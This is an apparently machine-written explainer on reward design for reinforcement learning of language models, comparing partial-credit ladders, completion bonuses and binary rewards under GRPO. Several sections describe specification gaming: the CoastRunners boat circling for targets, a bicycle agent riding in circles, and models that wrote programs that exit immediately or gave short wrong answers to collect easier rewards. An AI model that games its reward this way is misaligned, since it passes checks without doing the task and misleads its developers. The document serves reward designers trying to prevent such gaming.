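# Partial-credit rewards and completion bonuses in reinforcement learning of generative models: design and specification gaming

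## What is being trained, and why partial credit is offered

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it on models that generate computer programs, tool calls, proofs or molecules. The score often arrives only at the end of an attempt, and on a hard task nearly every attempt may score zero. Two common remedies are graded credit for incomplete work and a small bonus for ending an output properly. Either can help a model learn, but a model can also earn either one without doing the task.

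The example task throughout is to write a program that reads a number and prints its double. Two lines of Python are enough.

```
n = int(input())
print(2 * n)
```

### The model as a policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, is the model itself. The next state is the current state with the chosen token added, so all the randomness lies in the policy. The same description fits a model that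 chooses tool calls or places atoms, and "generative policy" covers any model that builds its output piece by piece.

A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. Eight requests for the doubling program produce eight rollouts, probably not all alike. Some end when the model emits a special end-of-sequence token. Others are cut off mid-line at the length limit, which is called truncation, but they still count as rollouts.

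In the usual set-up, as Yang and colleagues describe it, each intermediate token receives zero reward and the finished output receives a single numerical reward. All the tokens of the doubling program, good and bad, share that reward.

### From score to update

Policy-gradient methods use the reward to update the model's parameters. They move the parameters in the direction that makes a given rollout more probable, by an amount proportional to how good the rollout was. The simplest version, REINFORCE, scales each update by the raw reward, which gives a gradient estimate that is right on average but very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the policy's expected reward, reduces the noise. The difference is called the advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

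Older methods train a second network to supply the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without one. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. If their rewards are r₁ to r_G, the group-normalised advantage of rollout i is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

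where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight doubling programs are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct program gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. When GRPO scores only the finished output, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. A limit called clipping then restricts how much one update can gain from moving a token's probability. DeepSeek sampled 64 outputs per question and took its scores from a learned reward model; many later projects use a program that checks the answer.

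Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone success among eight rollouts +2.65 and each of four successes among eight +1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias towards questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. Dropping the division removes the bias, but it also reduces the weight of questions that the model solves only occasionally. The model may learn the most from those questions.

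GRPO also includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token as

$$\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

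where π_θ is the probability that the current policy gives the token and π_ref the probability that the reference model gives it. The expression is zero when the two agree. If the policy has doubled a token's probability, it comes to about 0.19, which DeepSeek multiplied by a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It offers less protection against a wrong program of an ordinary kind, because its size depends on how unusual the output is for the reference model, and correctness does not enter into it.

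### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

The simplest reward for a checkable task is binary, with 1 given if a verifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses this form in its statement of GRPO. In the doubling task, the verifier runs each program on the inputs 2, 5 and 7 and accepts it only if it prints 4, 10 and 14.

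Suppose a program reads the number, stores 2 * n in a variable and finishes without printing anything. Adding one line would fix it, but the verifier gets no output and returns 0, as it would for a program with a missing bracket or for gibberish. If the group also contains a correct program, GRPO pushes down all the tokens of the failed one equally, including those that did the arithmetic correctly. The correct program's positive advantage offsets some of this for the tokens the two share. If every rollout in the group fails, all the rewards are equal and the group provides no training signal.

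One solution is a partial-credit ladder, which replaces the single pass mark with ordered levels of increasing reward and reserves full credit for a correct output. Suppose a program receives 0.1 if it parses (obeys the grammar of the language), 0.2 if it also runs without an error, 0.5 if it passes at least one test and 1 if it passes them all. The table shows the pass/fail and ladder rewards for a group of four rollouts.

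| Program | Binary reward | Advantage | Ladder reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 2 * n | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.53 |
| Computes 2 * n, never prints it | 0 | −0.58 | 0.2 | −0.60 |
| Prints n + 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Missing bracket, does not parse | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.13 |

The ladder separates the three failures, which the binary reward treats alike, but its ordering is questionable. The program that prints n + 2 has the wrong formula and passes one test by luck, because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, yet it earns more than the program with the right formula and no print statement. An empty program would also earn 0.2, because it runs without an error. This verifier checks only whether a program parses, whether it runs and what it prints, so a ladder based on those checks can't give credit for anything else.

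The completion bonus addresses a different problem, outputs that don't finish. Suppose the model writes the correct two lines, then keeps explaining them until it reaches the token limit. If the training software needs a closing tag to find the program, this rollout also scores 0. A bonus of, say, 0.05 for emitting the tag or the end-of-sequence token encourages the policy to finish. In its simplest form, the bonus goes to any output that ends properly, even one that stops after a single word.

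### The score and the goal

The designer's true objective is a program that doubles any number. The three tests, the ladder and the bonus make up the proxy reward, the score that training uses. Even the strict binary reward is a proxy, because a program that prints 4 for 2, 10 for 5, 14 for 7 and nothing for any other input passes every test.

That program is a case of specification gaming, also known as reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which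 did what it was rewarded for. They expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, because stronger algorithms can find exploits that weaker ones miss.

Specification gaming describes what an output does, whereas over-optimisation describes the stretch of training in which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Early in training, the two often rise together, because most changes that raise the score also improve the output. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, point to earlier experiments in which both rose for a while, and then the true reward suddenly collapsed as the proxy kept rising.

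Skalse and colleagues also supplied the first formal definition of the underlying problem. Write J₁(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for its average under R₂. The pair R₁, R₂ is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

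A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

The ladder above fails this test. Suppose policy A writes a correct doubling program 30% of the time and unparseable text otherwise, so it averages 0.30 on the ladder. Policy B always writes a program that prints n + 2, and it averages 0.50 without ever writing a correct program.

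An incomplete reward can still be safe. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms, with a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

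This safety depends on the robot having so few policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that when Π contains every stochastic policy (every policy that may choose its actions at random), two reward functions that order policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives no training signal, so by this standard practically every useful ladder is hackable. The standard is deliberately strict, since a single bad trade anywhere in the set makes a pair hackable, however unlikely training is to find it. One way to get a more practical answer is to shrink the set. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in one of its proofs, which compares only the best policy under the proxy with the reference policy.

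### A bicycle and a boat

Misplaced intermediate rewards are older than language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and they observed that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

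Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides that quotes their account, illustrates the mistake with a numerical example. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and a designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward then earns +2 and a step back −1, so going forward and back again gains 1. If later rewards are not discounted, an agent that repeats this loop for long enough will earn more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward step would have made the loop a net loss.

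The better-known case, the boat, comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not directly by progressing round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward meant to guide learning, although OpenAI describes them as the game's own scoring.

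Both agents could collect the same reward repeatedly. A ladder that a verifier applies once, to a finished program, prevents this, because a program that runs without an error earns its 0.2 only once. The policy can still settle on a reward that it reaches reliably and stop trying for more. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, saw this when they trained Qwen and Llama language models on correctness plus a second, easier reward. When the second reward was for speed, models wrote programs that exited at once and solved nothing. When it was for responses under 200 tokens, a small Qwen model answered a remainder problem with an eight-token wrong guess; the version trained on correctness alone had answered correctly in 205 tokens. The rewards for speed and brevity are not partial credit, but they went to right and wrong outputs alike, and so does a completion bonus unless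 the designer restricts it to correct outputs.

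## Deciding whether to give partial credit

Whether partial credit helps depends mostly on what the model can do before training starts. If the model almost never produces a correct output, a binary reward gives the algorithm almost nothing to reinforce, and partial credit can get learning started. If it produces partly correct outputs far more often than correct ones, partial credit can reinforce the partly correct ones and leave the model stuck producing them.

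### When every rollout fails

Suppose the model solves a task with probability p, and GRPO samples a group of G independent rollouts. All G rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The table gives this probability for three group sizes.

| Chance of success, p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

Under a binary reward, a group of rollouts with no correct outputs provides no training signal, although generating it takes as much compute as generating a useful group. Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct output, but they don't reduce the compute needed per correct output. If each rollout has a 0.01 probability of being correct, 64 rollouts contain 0.64 correct outputs on average, whether they form one group or eight.

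A group in which every rollout succeeds is just as uninformative, so the probability of a wasted group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) point out that this probability is lowest at p = 1/2, where it is under 1% for groups of eight. They also prove that, if each token's gradient is bounded, the size of the average update under a binary reward is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)). The square root is 0.5 at p = 1/2 and about 0.1 at p = 0.01. They offer the analysis as a simplified intuition for why tasks of medium difficulty are more informative.

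Partial credit gives failed rollouts different scores, so a group of rollouts can provide a training signal before any of them succeeds. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives this reason for using partial credit to train a coding agent on 1,700 tasks. Under its reward, a rollout that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, unless it breaks a test of existing behaviour, which sets its score to 0.

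### A task the model had never solved

The clearest case for partial credit comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its puzzles are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts any tape containing a given sequence of colours. Sun and colleagues invented a programming syntax for these puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in earlier training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

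They then trained it with GRPO under three reward schemes. Training stagnated with a binary reward. With a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but fewer than 0.01% of rollouts passed every test. The third scheme used this fractional reward as a warm-up and then switched to the binary reward. The share of rollouts that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly, and by the end of training the model solved nearly every puzzle.

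The binary reward could work at such a low success rate because each training step sampled 768 rollouts (16 for each of 48 prompts). At a success rate of 0.1%, that comes to about three correct programs every four steps, so the warm-up only had to get the model to write a correct program occasionally.

Sun and colleagues saw the same abrupt rise with other model families, model sizes and problem domains. However, their puzzles of the same type share a solution strategy, so a model that discovers it can solve hundreds of them. In a mixed collection of programming problems, a single discovery is unlikely to help with as many.

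### How mediocre outputs attract probability

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) make the main theoretical case against partial credit in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They study a simplified policy with one prompt and a finite list of possible outputs. Each output y has a fixed feature vector φ(y), and its logit is the inner product of φ(y) and the policy's parameter vector θ. The output's probability π(y) is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in infinitely small steps.

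Shang and colleagues show that, if A(y) is the output's advantage over the policy's current average reward, the logit of y changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta_t\rangle = \pi_t(y)\,A_t(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{z\neq y}\pi_t(z)\,A_t(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle$$

The first term is the output's own contribution. The sum adds the effects of all the other outputs, which depend on how much their features overlap with those of y. If the feature vectors are orthonormal (each has length 1 and none overlap), the sum is zero and the rate is π(y)A(y).

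An output's probability matters as much as its advantage. The logit of a partly correct output with a small advantage and a high probability can rise faster than that of a correct output with a large advantage and a low probability. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the correct output may then become less likely even though its logit is rising.

Theorem 1 of the paper states how bad this can get. It assumes a best output y\*, a mediocre output whose reward lies between the best reward and the policy's initial average, and other outputs that all earn less than that average. Let t\* be the time that training needs to bring the average true reward close to its maximum. Let t₀ be the time it needs if the mediocre output instead earns the lowest reward. For any delay T, however long,

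$$t_\star - t_0 \ge T$$

provided that the initial probability of y\* is small enough. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre output, and y\* loses probability until the mediocre output is nearly certain. By then the average reward is almost equal to the mediocre reward, so the mediocre output has almost no advantage, and all the other outputs are too unlikely to contribute much. The gradient nearly vanishes and the policy takes a long time to leave. Without the mediocre reward, probability moves directly to y\*.

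If the initial probability of y\* is q, training with the mediocre reward provably takes at least on the order of q^(−14/13), while training without it takes at most on the order of 1/q. Making q a thousand times smaller therefore multiplies the guaranteed slowdown factor by only about 1.7. The actual slowdown may be larger, since these are bounds.

The assumptions are also restrictive. Shang and colleagues list the linear policy, exact gradients and single prompt as simplifications. The theorem also assumes orthonormal features, and its detailed version limits the starting probabilities. The bad outputs can have a combined probability of at most 10%, and y\* must have less than about 1.4%, so the model must already produce the mediocre, partly correct output more than 88% of the time when training starts.

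Their toy experiments show the same stalling from a less extreme start. The policy chose among five outputs, with a reward of 1 for the best, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre output started at a probability of 0.5 and the best at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stagnated. When Shang and colleagues lowered the mediocre reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best output. The difference in training time between the two reward settings grew as the best output's initial probability fell. They found similar trends when they estimated the gradient from sampled outputs.

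In the run that started at 0.05, the initial average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 = 0, so each output's advantage equals its reward. The mediocre output's logit therefore rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times as fast as the best output's, which rises at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05.

If a designer cares only about fully correct outputs, partial credit can slow training even without specification gaming. In the toy runs, the best output still earns the highest reward, so a policy that maximised the reward would produce it every time.

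### Three versions of the doubling program

The doubling task shows when partial credit stops helping and starts to hinder. Suppose the model can write only three programs: one that prints 2 * n, one that prints n + 2 and one with a missing bracket. They earn 1, 0.5 and 0 on the earlier ladder, and the model writes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. Their features are orthonormal, so training on one program doesn't directly change the logits of the others.

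The average reward is 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16, so the advantages are 0.84 for the correct program, 0.34 for the n + 2 program and −0.16 for the program with the missing bracket. Multiplying each advantage by its program's probability gives logit growth rates of 0.0084, 0.102 and −0.110, respectively.

The growth of a logit is not yet the growth of a probability, because all three logits move at once. The log-probability of an output changes at the rate

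$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y) = \pi(y)A(y) - \sum_z \pi(z)^2A(z)$$

where the sum runs over all the outputs, including y. For the correct program, this comes to 0.054. A binary reward gives 0.015, so partial credit raises the probability of the correct program more than three times as fast, even though it favours the wrong program still more. Most of the gain comes from the program with the missing bracket. The binary reward puts that program only 0.01 below average, whereas the ladder puts it 0.16 below and removes it faster, which frees probability for the other two.

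The n + 2 program gains the most, however, so the mixture changes. Suppose the probabilities become 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19.

| Probabilities of full, half and no credit | Partial credit | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.30, 0.69 | +0.054 | +0.015 |
| 0.01, 0.80, 0.19 | −0.037 | +0.017 |

*Rate of change of the correct program's log-probability.*

The correct program now loses probability under partial credit, while the binary reward still raises it. The n + 2 program still scores above average, so its probability grows. The program with the missing bracket has little probability left to lose, so part of that growth comes from the correct program. If the correct program stays at 0.01, partial credit stops raising its probability more than the binary reward does once the n + 2 program reaches about 0.48. From about 0.54, partial credit makes the correct program less likely.

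GRPO divides by the standard deviation, taken here over all outputs. This reduces the early benefit of partial credit from about 3.5 times the binary rate to 1.4 times, but it doesn't change any signs, so the later loss remains.

The calculation uses exact gradients, but real training estimates them from small groups. In the first mixture, 95% of groups of eight would have unequal rewards under partial credit, but only 8% would contain a correct program and so provide a signal under the binary reward. This favours partial credit early in training. In the second mixture, 83% of groups would have unequal rewards under partial credit and still only 8% would contain a correct program, so most of the updates would come from comparing the n + 2 program with the one that doesn't parse. A high share of groups with unequal rewards is therefore poor evidence of progress towards correct outputs.

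This result depends heavily on the assumption that the programs have nothing in common. If the features of the n + 2 program and the correct one have an inner product of c instead of 0, the rate under partial credit in the second mixture becomes −0.037 + 0.067c. This is positive when c exceeds about 0.56 and higher than the rate under the binary reward when c exceeds about 0.65. Shang and colleagues prove more generally that overlap in the same direction can remove the obstruction, while overlap in the opposite direction lengthens the delay and may prevent the policy from ever reaching the best output. If the partly correct and correct outputs are extremely similar, the policy may need partial credit to reach the best output.

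### Tests on language models

Shang and colleagues tested the prediction with instructions from IFBench, a benchmark of constraints that a program can check. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two constraints to each. In one dataset, the response had to start with a verb and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. In another, it had to contain exactly 13 numbers and put every word on a new line. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using either a partial-credit reward of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint or an all-or-nothing reward of 1 for satisfying both.

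When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas the binary reward could lead it to learn both. When the initial rates were similar, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, behaved the same way.

The advantage of the binary reward was unreliable. In the Qwen setting, the model learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable and success depended on sampling enough correct outputs. Shang and colleagues sampled 96 outputs per prompt, and these large groups probably helped too. At p = 0.01, a group of 96 contains no correct output 38% of the time, compared with 92% for a group of eight.

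Their appendix also includes exceptions. For some pairs of constraints, the model initially satisfied one far more often than the other but still quickly learned both with partial credit. With the binary reward, it sometimes learned both and sometimes didn't, often because it almost never satisfied the two together at first. A large difference in starting rates is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't determine the outcome. Shang and colleagues chose the published pairs as representative, so these pairs don't show how often each outcome occurs.

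Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in programming. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, they trained models on 3,521 problems with either a binary reward or the fraction of tests passed. They used GRPO and RLOO, a related method that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the average share of 403 test problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

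| Model and method | One attempt: binary | One attempt: partial | 16 attempts: binary | 16 attempts: partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

In the first of these settings, partial credit sped up early progress, but the lead disappeared. On single attempts, only Qwen3-4B shows a difference of more than 0.3 points, scoring higher with the binary reward. With 16 attempts, the binary reward leads by about two points in every row. The first model also learned nearly the same things from both rewards, as its two trained versions agreed on 97% of the training problems.

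Among groups with unequal rewards, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, so the partial scores were not too coarse to be useful. Li and colleagues therefore examined the direction of the updates. They collected 392 problems on which no rollout in the group was fully correct, took one small training step on each group, and measured how much more likely a known correct solution became. The change was close to zero. Adding a correct program to the group produced a noticeably larger increase with either reward.

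They attribute this to partial scores that rank failed programs poorly. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, compared each failed program with the correct solution and classified it as either fixable with a small change or wrong in its basic approach. In 57.4% of the 392 problems, the update encouraged at least one program with the wrong approach while discouraging at least one that was nearly right. One encouraged program, which divided a huge product by each entry of a matrix, passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. It scored higher than a program that used a better method but contained a logical error.

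The classification relies on one model's judgement and one reference solution per problem, so it may misclassify a program that is close to a different correct solution. The step-by-step measurement covers only one early checkpoint and one update at a time. The comparison of final success rates doesn't depend on either, and is the stronger reason to doubt that a denser reward improves the final model.

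Li and colleagues also tried a two-stage scheme like the one that worked on the Manufactoria puzzles. They used partial credit for the first 256 of 768 steps and the binary reward for the rest. The model solved 40.6% of test problems on single attempts, the same share as with the binary reward throughout. The most likely explanation for the different results is that the binary reward initially had no correct output to reinforce on the Manufactoria puzzles, while the models solved enough of the programming problems for it to work from the start.

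Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, reached a similar result on tasks that require a model to combine familiar parts in new ways, such as turning "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of commands. Reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable, so they first trained the models on worked examples. They then compared a binary reward with separate credit for using the right commands and arranging them in the right pattern. Across two models and eight test settings, partial credit scored higher in 7 of the 16 comparisons and the binary reward in 9. The largest difference, about five points, favoured partial credit and occurred when a Llama model was tested on sequences longer than those in its training data. Once training on worked examples has made correct outputs reasonably common, the choice of reward may matter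 little.

### Easier tasks and discarded groups

One alternative to partial credit is to keep the binary reward but change which tasks contribute to the updates, starting with tasks that the model sometimes solves. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* trained a coding agent on 1,000 repository tasks before 700 terminal tasks because the untrained model had a slightly higher pass rate on the repository tasks. It also gave partial credit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either the task order or the partial credit.

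Mahrooghi and colleagues choose tasks automatically, using a second, smaller model to predict from each question how much the rewards in its group will vary. Training favours the questions with the highest predicted variation. On a collection of over 3 million mathematics problems, this raised the final accuracy of all five models tested, for example from 48.3% to 52.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The models reached the accuracy of ordinary GRPO in 28% to 64% fewer steps, even though the second model occupied one of the eight GPUs. The method requires a pool that contains some questions of medium difficulty, because it can't create a signal if the model being trained fails every available task.

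The other alternative is to discard all-fail groups and keep sampling until the batch contains enough useful ones. This prevents all-fail groups from diluting the update, but as Mahrooghi and colleagues note, generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute. Discarding is practical when success is uncommon, but it takes a great deal of compute when success is almost unknown. With groups of eight, the sampler needs about 3 groups to find one with a success at p = 0.05, about 13 groups (104 rollouts) at p = 0.01, and about 125 groups at p = 0.001.

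### A procedure for choosing

The decision should start with how well the policy performs before RL training. This can be measured by drawing many rollouts for each of a sample of training tasks, at the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and length limit that training will use, and recording the highest level each rollout reaches. A few dozen attempts won't distinguish a task the policy rarely solves from one it can't solve. Even 128 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Pooling similar tasks gives a better estimate.

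The next step is to calculate the share of groups that would have unequal rewards under each scheme. This is best done for each task and then averaged, because using the average success rate can mislead. If half the tasks have a success rate of p = 0.2 and half have p = 0, the average is 0.1, which implies that 57% of groups of eight would have unequal rewards. The true share is 42%, and all of those groups come from the easier half.

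Reading some of the partly correct outputs can also inform this decision. Partial credit is more likely to help the model towards a full solution if most of these outputs need only a small repair. If they get their scores from an approach that can't succeed, the credit will mostly reinforce that approach.

The evidence then suggests these starting choices:

| Fully correct outputs | Partly correct outputs | Starting choice |
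|---|---|---|
| Common enough that many groups mix successes and failures | At any rate | Binary reward |
| Rare | Much more common | Binary reward, with larger groups or easier tasks first |
| Rare | About as rare | Either reward |
| None found | In some rollouts | Partial credit as a warm-up, then a binary reward |
| None found | In no rollouts, or in nearly all | Supervised examples, easier tasks or different levels |

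The last row covers levels that don't distinguish one rollout from another. If every rollout parses, for instance, credit for parsing adds the same amount to each score and leaves the advantages unchanged.

No experiment has established general cut-offs for "common" and "rare". *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026), which trains language models to withhold chosen knowledge, gives one example. Its supervised warm-up stops once more than 10% of sampled outputs earn the full reward. GRPO then stops early if 5% of groups or fewer have unequal rewards, averaged over the first pass through the data. If each output has a 10% chance of success, 57% of groups of eight would contain at least one success, well above the 5% cut-off.

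The designer should then run a short trial of both rewards, with several runs of each, because Shang and colleagues' binary reward succeeded in only about half of their runs. The designer should track the rate of fully correct outputs separately from the average score, since in the doubling example partial credit keeps raising the average score after the correct program starts to disappear. If that happens in a real run, the designer should reduce the credit or switch to the binary reward while the policy still produces some correct outputs to reinforce.

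## Choosing the levels and how they are checked

A designer who gives partial credit must choose which incomplete outputs earn it and how a verifier will recognise them. A good level divides the model's failures into groups of reasonable size, and the outputs above it are closer to correct than those below it. Counting failures shows how evenly a level divides them, but it is harder to establish whether the level puts them in the right order.

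### From failures to levels

The designer counts failures by sampling rollouts from the model, running every available check on each one and recording what went wrong. Sijwali and Saha (2026) did this in *SecureCodeRL* for three open code models of about 7 billion parameters, using APPS+, a collection of programming problems that require exact printed output. The models passed all the tests on 1.3% to 14.3% of the problems. About 60% of the failed programs printed the wrong output, 25% printed nothing, 8% ran out of time, 5% crashed and 2% ran out of memory.

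One way to compare sets of levels is to calculate the probability that two randomly chosen failures would earn different scores. If the levels divide the failures into groups with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, this probability is

$$1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

The table applies the formula to these counts, assuming that programs that crash, time out or run out of memory print nothing.

| Levels below full credit | Shares of failures | Chance of different scores |
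|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Runs without an error | 15%, 85% | 25.5% |
| Prints something | 40%, 60% | 48% |
| Both | 15%, 25%, 60% | 55.5% |
| Both, plus a level for each kind of error | 8%, 5%, 2%, 25%, 60% | 56.8% |

Separate levels for timeouts, crashes and memory errors add almost nothing, because they don't divide the largest group, the 60% of failures in which the program prints the wrong output. The next level should divide that group, for example by the share of tests passed.

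The failure counts should come from the model that the designer will train. Sijwali and Saha's list has no category for programs that don't parse, although 17% to 80% of the three models' outputs didn't, so its shares probably describe only programs that ran. The model they later trained was much smaller, with 1.3 billion parameters. After supervised training, only 45% of its programs parsed, so its most common failure was one that the list omits.

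Their ladder gives 0 to a program that doesn't parse, 0.2 to one that parses, 0.4 to one that also runs, and 0.6 to one that also prints something. A program that passes k of T tests earns 0.6 + 0.4k/T. This score makes up 60% of the reward. The other 40% is a security score from Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for risky patterns.

The evidence for this ladder is a pilot with 20 prompts per model. Sijwali and Saha trained three variants with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a second network as the baseline. The supervised model's programs parsed on 9 prompts and never passed a test. The best PPO variant's programs parsed on 12 prompts and passed at least one test on a single prompt, while the other two variants did worse than the supervised model. The best variant also had more training, because it started from another variant's checkpoint. Sijwali and Saha did not run PPO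 with a binary reward for comparison, and they list that among the experiments still needed.

The reported rewards also look too low for the ladder. Every output received the full security score, which contributes 0.4. If 45% of the supervised model's programs parse, the ladder adds at least 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.054, so the model should average at least 0.45, but its reported average is 0.40. The best variant should average at least 0.47, but its reported average is 0.41. These averages would fit a score based only on the fraction of tests passed, which is zero for nearly every program. If training used that score too, the pilot didn't test the ladder.

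### Six ladders compared

CodeRL (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was an early method for training code models on execution results. Accounts of it usually give four reward values, from −1 for a program that doesn't compile to +1 for one that passes every test.

Later ladders cover other kinds of output. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a small model to write programs for Kaggle data-science competitions. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, used a four-stage reward for interactive web applications. Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, rewarded sequences of tool calls. Su, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *ComfySearch*, rewarded graphs that describe image and video pipelines.

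| Ladder | Lowest reward | Partial credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | −1: doesn't compile | −0.6: runtime error; −0.3: fails a test | +1: passes every test |
| SecureCodeRL (correctness part) | 0: doesn't parse | 0.2: parses; 0.4: runs; 0.6: prints something; then 0.6 + 0.4k/T | 1: passes every test |
| Engineering agents | −10: fails completely | 0.1 more for each milestone printed | The competition score, generally between −1 and 1 |
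| Web applications | 0: wrong format or source-code error | 0.1: judged unable to run; above 0.2: runs but misses requirements | 1: no reported faults |
| TIER | 0: calls can't be parsed | Up to 0.1 for format, 0.3 for matching the tools' definitions and 0.1 for running | 1: a further 0.5 for the correct answer |
| ComfySearch | −1: invalid format or inconsistent trace | 0.67 upwards, by share of the reference's node types | 1: contains all of them |

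*TIER's components add up to 10; the table divides them by 10.*

Among the failures that Sijwali and Saha counted, CodeRL's reward levels would set apart only the programs that crash, time out or run out of memory. The other 85% would all earn −0.3, whether they print nothing or fail one test in a hundred.

### Additive and gated credit

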